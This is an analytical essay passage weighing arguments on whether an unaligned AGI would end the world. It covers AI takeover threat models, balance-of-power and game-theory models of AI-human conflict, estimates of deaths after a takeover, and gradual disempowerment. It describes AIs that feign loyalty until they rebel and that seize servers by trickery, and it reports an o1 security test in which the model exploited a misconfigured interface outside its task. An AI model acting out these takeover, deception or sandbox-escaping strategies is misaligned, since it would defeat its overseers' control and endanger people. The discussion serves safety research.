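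Karnofsky makes a good case that an AGI with human-level intelligence could overpower humanity if its copies coordinated. They probably could, since they would have the same weights and could exchange messages. Salib and Goldstein think it may be best to treat copies with identical goals as a single decision-maker. But copies with the same weights could still have conflicting interests. If each copy cares only about its own reward, it may gain more by reporting a conspiracy than by joining one. The copies would also begin without factories, farms or soldiers, so their chances would depend heavily on how many robots and weapons people had already connected to them.

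### Barak's comparison with North Korea

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other states are much stronger. Barak concludes that the harm an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not its absolute power.

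Barak accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it were the only one. But he expects there to be many, and he treats computing power as a rough measure of how much intelligence each side controls. Some of this computing power would go to attackers, some to defenders, and most to people who just want to make money. He thinks people can keep the peace if the defenders have enough of an advantage, as police forces and armies have over criminals and terrorists today.

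How much is enough depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose it takes *k* units of computing to defend against one unit used for attack. If all the computing in the world is on one side or the other, the defenders hold out as long as the attackers' share is below

1/(1 + *k*).

That is half if attack and defence are equally easy, about 9 percent if *k* is 10, and about 1 percent if *k* is 100. Barak argues only that the ratio is finite and that it becomes less favourable to attackers as they try to kill a larger share of humanity. He doesn't claim to know its value. He also points out that better intelligence would often have helped the defender most, as before Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

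In the discussion under the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people could win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, but he didn't think defence would be easy. Barak thought that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause as much damage as possible. A reply suggested that, for some engineered bacteria, even 5,000 defenders might not keep the death toll below 30 percent.

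An AI also would not have to kill everyone to win. The same reply gives the example of a hypothetical AI that controls 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 percent of its opponents. The survivors would have about 0.05 percent of the resources, half as much as the AI, which could then outgrow them.

Another commenter expected superintelligent AI to produce a century of technical progress in five years, including several very lethal technologies. If ten of these appeared and people had an independent 90 percent chance of containing each, they would have only a 35 percent chance of containing them all. Barak expects aligned systems to discover such technologies first if they have most of the computing power, which would give people time to prepare. He adds that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly governments can impose drastic measures. Early discovery and fast government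 action would reduce the danger from each technology, but neither gives much reason to think defenders would always be ready.

### Who holds the computing power

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among companies and governments won't help if their AIs cooperate against people, because the outcome depends on the total resources on each side. Barak also compares the resources on each side, but he expects most AIs to be on humanity's side.

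Suppose five companies each own a fifth of the world's AI computing, and one company's system is unaligned. If the other four commit all their computing to defence, they have a four-to-one advantage. If they keep 90 percent of it on ordinary business, they have only 8 percent of the world's AI computing for defence against the unaligned system's 20 percent. This is why Barak wants developers always to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing to safety. And if similar training gave all five companies' systems the same fault, unaligned systems would control nearly all the computing.

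The chance that several systems fail together therefore matters more than the number of companies. Commenters on Barak's essay disagreed about how likely this is. Some expected one project to pull ahead and fill its data centres with copies of its AI, which would all share any fault. Another thought that different companies would produce AIs with quite different values. But even AIs with different values might cooperate against people if each expected to gain.

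Legal ownership can also be a misleading guide to who controls computers. In Karnofsky's example of the hijacked servers, a company owns every machine and pays the electricity bill, but the AI decides what the machines do. Anyone who calculated Barak's ratio from company accounts would wrongly count those machines as under the company's control. An AI that waits for a good moment to rebel also looks much like a loyal one, so people might not learn the real ratio until the fighting starts. Barak proposes investing heavily in monitoring, and he thinks companies will pay for alignment because unreliable systems are less useful. That commercial incentive works for faults that customers notice, but it does less about an AI that is extremely helpful in order to get more computers.

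Barak gives a good reason to reject the claim that any unaligned superintelligence would end the world, since one such system could exist among stronger aligned ones. His argument is less reassuring about an overwhelming superintelligence, which would by definition be stronger than its opponents.

### From a controllable AI to an uncontrollable one

A human-level AGI that would lose any war with humanity could still be extremely dangerous if it created a much stronger successor. To do this, it would need computers, time and a chance to work unobserved, and people can try to deny it all three.

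The AGI would also have an alignment problem, since a successor with different goals might be as bad for the AGI as for people. An AGI that didn't know how to pass on its goals might hesitate to build a successor, or might prefer to improve itself in small steps that it could check.

Rapid self-improvement could make a controllable AI uncontrollable before people reacted. Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes *w* times as much work as the one before, it takes *w*/2 times as long.

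With *w* = 1.5, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after four years, but real progress would run into physical limits long before infinity. With *w* = 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Real progress would also be slower if researchers had to wait for experiments, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

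One commenter on Barak's essay put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain such a loop at perhaps 55 percent. The commenter added that the growth needn't be arbitrarily fast, and that people might have time to win a war against an AI even if it went from the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to superintelligence in six months. The 55 percent is one person's judgement. A more direct test would be to see whether equal improvements in software take less and less time when the supply of computers stays the same.

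Self-improvement also matters for Barak's balance of power because it can make a small lead decisive. Suppose a developer is six months behind a rival. If both developers' systems double in ability every year, the rival's system is about 1.4 times as able. If they double every month, it is 64 times as able, and the defenders' larger number of computers would be much less of an advantage.

Barak doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. AI is much better at some tasks than others, industries adopt it at different speeds, and companies in many countries are building it. He thinks people may recognize AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions. Without a single moment of arrival, several developers are more likely to have similar systems at any given time. An expert AI researcher also probably won't have a quiet period to work out how to align AI before anyone deploys powerful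 agents.

### Cooperation and avoidance in nature

A party that could win a fight doesn't always start one. Ethiopian wolves could easily prey on young gelada monkeys, but they leave them alone, and the geladas let the wolves wander nearby. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to find rodents. People might be able to exterminate jellyfish with enough effort, but it is easier to swim somewhere else, and we ignore most plankton.

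Optimists think creatures with different aims usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. They argue that greater ability wouldn't make extermination more likely, since it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier.

This has the same weakness as counting reward functions, because the result depends on which cases one counts. Most pairs of species don't compete for anything important. But rainforest animals did badly when people wanted their land, although nobody hated the animals, and an AI that wanted energy, land and computers would compete with us similarly. People could also build a rival to the AI, whereas jellyfish can't build a rival to us. Avoiding a dangerous neighbour would take the AI effort every year, but it would have to eliminate one only once.

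The optimists are still right that one can't predict an attack from ability alone. It depends on what each side would gain and lose.

### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" and "AIs" as two players, each of whom can attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it, and an attack by the AI is anything that permanently prevents people from pursuing their goals. They assign these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

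| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People do better by attacking the AIs than by ignoring them, whatever the AIs do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The same reasoning applies to the AIs, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

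The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that winning frees up resources, that fighting destroys some, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that a war between two attackers does the most damage. They base the payoffs partly on present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40 percent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the AI can predict this. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including some in which peace is easier.

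People and the AI can't avoid conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A promise never to switch the AI off isn't very credible either, since people would give up more by keeping it as the AI became more valuable. Threats of punishment don't help if the AI already expects people to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then supply a cancer cure in return for computing time that it uses for its own goals. They show why enforcement matters with an ordinary sale. The buyer's payoff comes first in each pair:

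| Buyer and seller | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the buyer pays | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Only the seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a contract, a sale doesn't happen because each side does better by cheating. A contract lets a court penalize cheating, so that each side does better by keeping the deal. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of deals could eventually make peace worth more than victory. In the game where each side can attack or ignore the other, a successful surprise attack brings the attacker 2,000 more than peace. If trade added 100 a year to each side's payoff, peace would match that gain after 20 years, provided both sides cared enough about payoffs that far ahead.

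War is still possible when the two sides trade, because a side that expects an attack is better off attacking. But if each side expects the other to keep trading, neither has a reason to start a war. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help create that expectation by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

The comparison may overstate the benefits of trade, because a victorious AI could keep producing things. If it could replace its human trading partners with robots and more copies of itself, it would lose only the difference between what people did for it and what the replacements could do.

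### How long a bargain can last

Two sides can also prefer a bargain to a war because war destroys resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent. In general, if the AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *c* of all resources, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *c*) from a war and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The table starts with their example and applies the same calculation to stronger AIs.

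| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | AI expects from war | People expect from war | Human shares both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1–2% |

A peaceful bargain exists in every row, but people get very little from it once the AI is almost sure to win with few losses. Moving from one row to the next is also dangerous. If people expect the AI's chances of winning to rise from 50 to 99 percent, they have a reason to attack now, and the AI has a reason to expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein compare the problem to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They think gains from trade can outweigh this fear.

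Trade can be worthwhile even for an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 units of server maintenance, while a person can do one unit of either. For each unit of maintenance, the AI gives up 10 units of research, but the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person the equivalent of five units of research for each unit of maintenance, both gain. If the AI became ten times better at research but no better at maintenance, the person's help would be even more valuable to it.

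The calculation leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the person alive. If those resources could run machines that do more maintenance than the person does, the AI gains by replacing the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could end this way if energy were scarce, though they suggest that a powerful AI might solve the shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors. They also accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. But they think an AI would have to be very powerful for this to be true, because it would need to win with almost no risk and before people could destroy their own resources out of spite.

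Any such bargain is weak because it lasts only while each side needs or fears the other. Better robots would reduce an AI's need for people, and better weapons and security would reduce its fear of them. Both could come from the research that people pay it to do. Property rights would also let an AI legally acquire the protected buildings and servers that Karnofsky's AIs have to obtain by trickery.

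Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people. They argue that rights would make no difference for the weakest and strongest systems, and that for the rest, rights would prevent a conflict more often than cause one. This seems plausible for an AI that will remain moderately powerful for decades. But an AI that expects to become much stronger within a few years has a good reason to keep its contracts until then, so a perfect trading record wouldn't show what it would do afterwards.

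## What would happen to people after an AI takeover

Suppose an unaligned AI has overpowered humanity and no longer needs anything from people. Whether it has "ended the world" depends on which of four outcomes the phrase refers to:

- *Extinction*: no humans are left alive.
- *Mass death*: a large share of people die, perhaps billions, but some survive.
- *Permanent disempowerment*: people survive but lose control over their future for good.
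- *Loss of most of the future's value*: whatever happens to people now alive, the future contains only a small part of the good it could have contained.

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI takeover could meet this definition without killing anyone. If the AI left people the Earth but kept every other planet and star, humanity would lose nearly everything it might have built elsewhere. An AI that killed half of humanity and then broke down would not meet the definition if the survivors rebuilt, which they might do within a few centuries.

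Disempowerment also has to be permanent to count. People often hand over decisions, to pilots and pension funds for instance, and can take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats people as disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Both could be true even if people remained numerous and rich.

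In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed there was a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans would die because of one. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that require no takeover. He advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

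### Why an indifferent AI might kill us

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain what people should expect from an AI that neither likes nor hates them. His first reason is that living things contain energy the AI could use. The Sun has far more, but an indifferent AI can take both. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere"), the Earth freezes even if the AI leaves living things alone.

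Soares also sees a reason for an AI to kill people in the risk that they would build a rival superintelligence, and he expects that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever. A commenter replied that running several superintelligent guards for each person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. That is a good answer if the AI has some reason to keep people, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to spend energy on the guards.

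Trade would protect people only until the AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses are still around mostly because some people like having them. An AI that liked having us around would spare us, but he thinks making an AI care about us even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

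Christiano replied under the essay that the chance of a takeover killing billions was more like 50 percent than 99 percent, and that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from faster growth, because industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month.

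Keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for it could be enough. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and Christiano pointed out that we spend much more than that on goals such as protecting the environment and respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. He thought total indifference was possible, but that we were more likely to be killed by a war between AIs in which each needs to grow fast, a weak AI that kills people to secure its victory, or an AI with a particular goal that conflicts with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

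Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that didn't care at all. Both men expect such an AI to spare no one, but they disagree about how likely such an AI is.

### Yudkowsky on a little sunlight

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 0.45 billionths of the sky, so a superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for us would lose that share of the Sun's energy. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which reprints his argument, compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't send you the money. Offering to trade for the sunlight probably wouldn't help either, since a superintelligence could use the light to make more of what it values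 than people could.

Yudkowsky stresses that his point is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, and whether he did would depend far more on his wanting it than on his wealth. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Christiano that sparing us would take very little of an AI's resources. The Arnault comparison defeats the argument that this makes us safe, but it doesn't show whether an AI would want to spare us.

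The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would try to use all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues briefly that a company would replace an AI that was content with one solar panel. The same commercial pressure works against agents that switch themselves off. He adds that training on hard problems makes systems persistent. During a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret o1 was looking for. This is decent evidence that training rewards persistence on a task, but persisting at a security puzzle is very different from trying to use all of a star's energy.

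### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to be very bad but finds it implausible that it would almost certainly kill everyone, tried in 2025 to put numbers on these considerations. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives his result: if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and on average about 50 percent of people die. (Redwood Research is an AI safety nonprofit.)

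His definitions affect the numbers. He doesn't count it as a takeover if an AI became dominant through trade with people and mostly kept its side of the deals. Extinction means that the takeover kills every human within 300 years. "Death" includes changes that a person would consider about as bad as dying, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. People who agree to have their minds copied into a computer don't count as dead.

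Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The first is industrial expansion. If AIs with total power cover the Earth in factories, or take it apart for material, they will kill everyone as a side effect unless something motivates them not to. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the AIs could go on to use the resources of a vast number of galaxies, he estimates that keeping people alive would probably reduce their eventual resources by well under a billionth. Preserving only digital copies of people might reduce them by a trillionth.

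He then estimates whether the AIs would pay this. He gives an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because somebody else, such as aliens they meet later, would pay them to. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. That leaves

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and saves people. He raises this a little because the AIs might care much more than that, and because some might not want rapid expansion. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

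The second cause is hostility. Training involves people constantly, so an AI might develop strong preferences about them, some of which could lead it to kill them. The third is the takeover itself. Killing people may help an AI gain or keep power, and failed attempts by other AIs may also kill many people. A weaker AI would probably have to kill more people because it would have fewer other ways to secure its victory.

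| Cause | Chance of extinction | Chance that many die | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Hostile motives | 4% | 8% | Not given |
| The takeover itself (if expansion doesn't cause extinction) | 5% | Not given | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, close to his total of 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people die on average. Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets the 35 percent, but treating the three causes as independent gives nearly the same figure. The average over all takeovers is then

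0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

All these inputs are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and no experiment can show how often a superintelligence would care slightly about people. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the discussion under Soares's essay, he had earlier given a one in three chance of extinction, and later lowered his estimate of the chance that more than 99 percent of people die from 50 to about 20 percent.

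The result depends most on the 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. One reader found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance that such a motive exists and saves people falls from 68 to 12 percent, and industrial expansion becomes very likely to kill nearly everyone.

### Would a little concern be enough?

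Greenblatt says that an AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them if the AI is impatient. Suppose an AI values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait, which is more patient than most people are. A month's delay would then reduce the value of everything it hopes to gain by about 0.08 percent, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that most AIs that are impatient would be less interested in a takeover whose benefits come slowly, and more willing to accept a deal with people.

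Competition could make an AI lose even more by saving people. Two AIs of equal size might each double their industry every month and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one of them waits a month to save people, it will be half as large as its rival, and its share of the universe will fall from a half to a third. If both agree to wait, each loses only the tiny amount in Greenblatt's calculation, so the result depends on whether AIs can make agreements and trust them. Christiano considered this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

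An AI's concern for people could also fade over time. The AI that wins may build successors, which build others, and this concern might not survive many generations if it uses resources and brings no advantage. Christiano replies that the selection pressure against using a trillionth of one's resources for kindness is close to zero. He seems right about a settled future with plenty of resources, but people would first have to survive a race, when the pressure would be much stronger.

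A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them even a small share of its resources. If saving the Earth meant giving up a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a living humanity to a dead one could likewise choose the galaxy over saving the Earth.

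Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that billionth, which is common in people. Even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare anyone. The objection makes his 85 percent estimate harder to believe, because the estimate depends on the AI having a particular kind of concern that resembles human restraint, but it doesn't refute the estimate.

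Even an AI willing to use resources to keep humans around might keep something other than us. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but then remove the suffering of wild animals and whatever else they dislike about it, so that what they preserve may no longer be nature.

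Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound more precise and rarer than it is. When people try to help a weaker creature and it plainly hates the help, most try something else. Humans can say that they don't want an AI to kill or replace them, so an AI that cared about their wishes wouldn't need a perfect theory of those wishes to leave them alive. Soares worries more about changes that people accept one at a time, until they reach a state they would have rejected at the start. He asks whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. The exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

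Christiano's argument is stronger for the first years after a takeover, when people can still object clearly. Soares's worry is harder to answer on a timescale of centuries, especially if the AI is good at changing people's minds.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The writer John Clark Levin also expects high average fatalities, but he thinks few takeovers would kill about half of humanity. In 2026, he gave a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that it causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo.

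Levin thinks people would fight back desperately if they saw, for example, that the oceans were about to boil. The AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. It would kill billions as a mere side effect only if it cared enough about people to take power gently, but too little to mind their deaths afterwards. He also thinks that human defences tend to hold and then fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals keep the death rate low until they are full, and an army protects its civilians until the enemy defeats it.

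He compares the range of outcomes to that of airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a share in between, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by letting us survive. When today's systems defy people, he says, they are usually hallucinating or playing a malicious character.

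Human disasters don't always follow Levin's pattern. The Black Death killed about a third to a half of Europe's population, and a fairly weak AI that took over using an engineered disease might kill a similar share of people. Greenblatt's numbers don't conflict with the pattern, because they are averages. If 35 percent of people die on average when humanity survives, many takeovers could kill almost no one while some kill nearly everyone.

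Levin puts the average share killed in a takeover at about 89 percent. One gets this figure by treating all the cases with under 1 percent dead as cases without a takeover, and assuming that the intermediate cases kill half of humanity:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.89.

If ten of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the average would fall to 70 percent. Much of the gap between 89 percent and Greenblatt's 50 percent may therefore come from different expectations about how many takeovers would be bloodless.

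### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that small, steady improvements in AI could be enough to cause this. The economy, the state and culture have served people tolerably well partly because they have needed people in order to function. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

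This can happen through ordinary choices. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have. The government then collects more tax from data centres and less from wages, so it has more to lose by annoying data centre owners than by annoying voters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before independent AI agents. The early stages might therefore look like normal competition for jobs.

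*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares such governments with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live largely on oil income and so depend less on their citizens' work. It describes most people in these countries as living in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The oil states are better evidence that a government can stay rich without answering to its people, and that it may still share some of the money.

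People could lose influence only relative to AI, or they could lose it in absolute terms until they can no longer get what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how the worse outcome could happen: AI displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Gradual disempowerment could then cause mass death even if no AI tried to kill anyone.

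*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on the philosopher Adam Bales to distinguish three ways people can lose power. AI can dominate them by actively ruling them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by becoming the main force that shapes the future. A violent takeover would probably do all three. Gradual change could disenfranchise people while leaving them comfortable, and they might not notice until it was too late to reverse the change.

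Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another route to existential catastrophe that needs no takeover. In her "accumulative" picture, smaller AI-related harms build up and interact, weakening society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each do little harm add up to a great deal of it. In the more usual "decisive" picture, a superintelligence causes one abrupt, enormous event.

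In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made honest public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, because a government that nobody trusts can't easily organize a response to an epidemic or a blackout. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then bring the whole system down.

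Kulveit's scenario could end in a rich, orderly world that people no longer control, while Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse. Neither requires an AGI with alien goals. Both could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so preventing AI from disobeying wouldn't remove either danger. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing their scenario would take international coordination, regulation and new research into how to keep institutions responsive to people.

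*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human society comes under growing strain. This assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because advanced AI depends on power grids, chip factories and investors, which a failing society would struggle to keep. A partial collapse might slow AI down and give people time to recover. The assumption is less of a problem for gradual disempowerment, which can continue during an economic boom, when people would have less reason to stop it.

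## Whether existing AI systems already disprove the claim

None of these disasters has happened, although several prominent people say that AGI is already here. That suggests a short argument against the universal claim:

1. On some definitions, AGI already exists.
2. The existing systems are unaligned, at least to some degree.
3. The world has not ended.

If all this is true, then under those definitions not every unaligned AGI would end the world. A defender of the claim can reply that a system that has done nothing terrible so far might still do something terrible next year. But that reply gets weaker each time a company replaces a model with a newer one, because the old model then has few chances left to do anything.

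### The case in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models are generally intelligent. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, their standard for general intelligence is ability in many fields and strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either, and they complain that people often confuse AGI with superintelligence.

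Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a machine needs to pass as human in a typed chat. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the humans. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

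They also say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their admission that present models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Leaving autonomy out of the requirements makes their conclusion easier to defend but much less useful to a critic of the universal claim. If AGI can be an oracle, humanity's survival alongside it is weak evidence that humanity would survive agents of the same ability.

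Several philosophers objected in the comments on that page. Daniel Story pointed out that the four researchers define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it human-centred bias to require a body, even though humans can control bodies. Will Conner thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations, and that the researchers dismissed this too quickly. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed input. The table would behave perfectly without understanding anything, so he concludes that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence and that we should also consider how a system works.

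Maudlin may be right about intelligence, but his point has little bearing on danger. A table that always contained the best next step in a cyberattack would do as much damage as a mind that thought of each step. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a more relevant objection, which is that the *Nature* paper slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Some definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, require autonomy, so a system could have general intelligence in the paper's sense without being AGI by OpenAI's definition.

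### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, published a short reply in *Nature* with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people now announce its arrival only because they have weakened the term. It also argues that high test scores are poor evidence of AGI, since each test isolates a narrow skill and companies increasingly train their models on similar questions.

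They add that very different processes can produce the same output. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but this doesn't show that they could reason about people. In a more recent comparison, language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

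Some of their evidence was soon out of date. They discounted the open mathematical problems that AI had solved, partly because some were obscure, but by November the newest one was clearly not obscure. They also cite an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That estimate is of economic gains, which depend on costs and how fast firms change as well as on what the models can do.

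Their remaining complaint is that current systems lack persistent goals and need people to set and check their tasks. Chen and his co-authors accept much of this description. The two groups mainly disagree about whether AGI requires goals, so accepting both accounts of the models would not settle whether to call them AGI.

### Astra's scores

The debate restarted in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that it had arrived. Neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it.

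Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. Humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long records. With this second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

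The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Other companies caught up within weeks. By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't name the harness, but it has GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, so the scores probably come from the more generous one. Near-perfect scores make the test less useful for comparing the best models, and they can't show how well those models handle tasks without a definite goal.

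### Declarations since October

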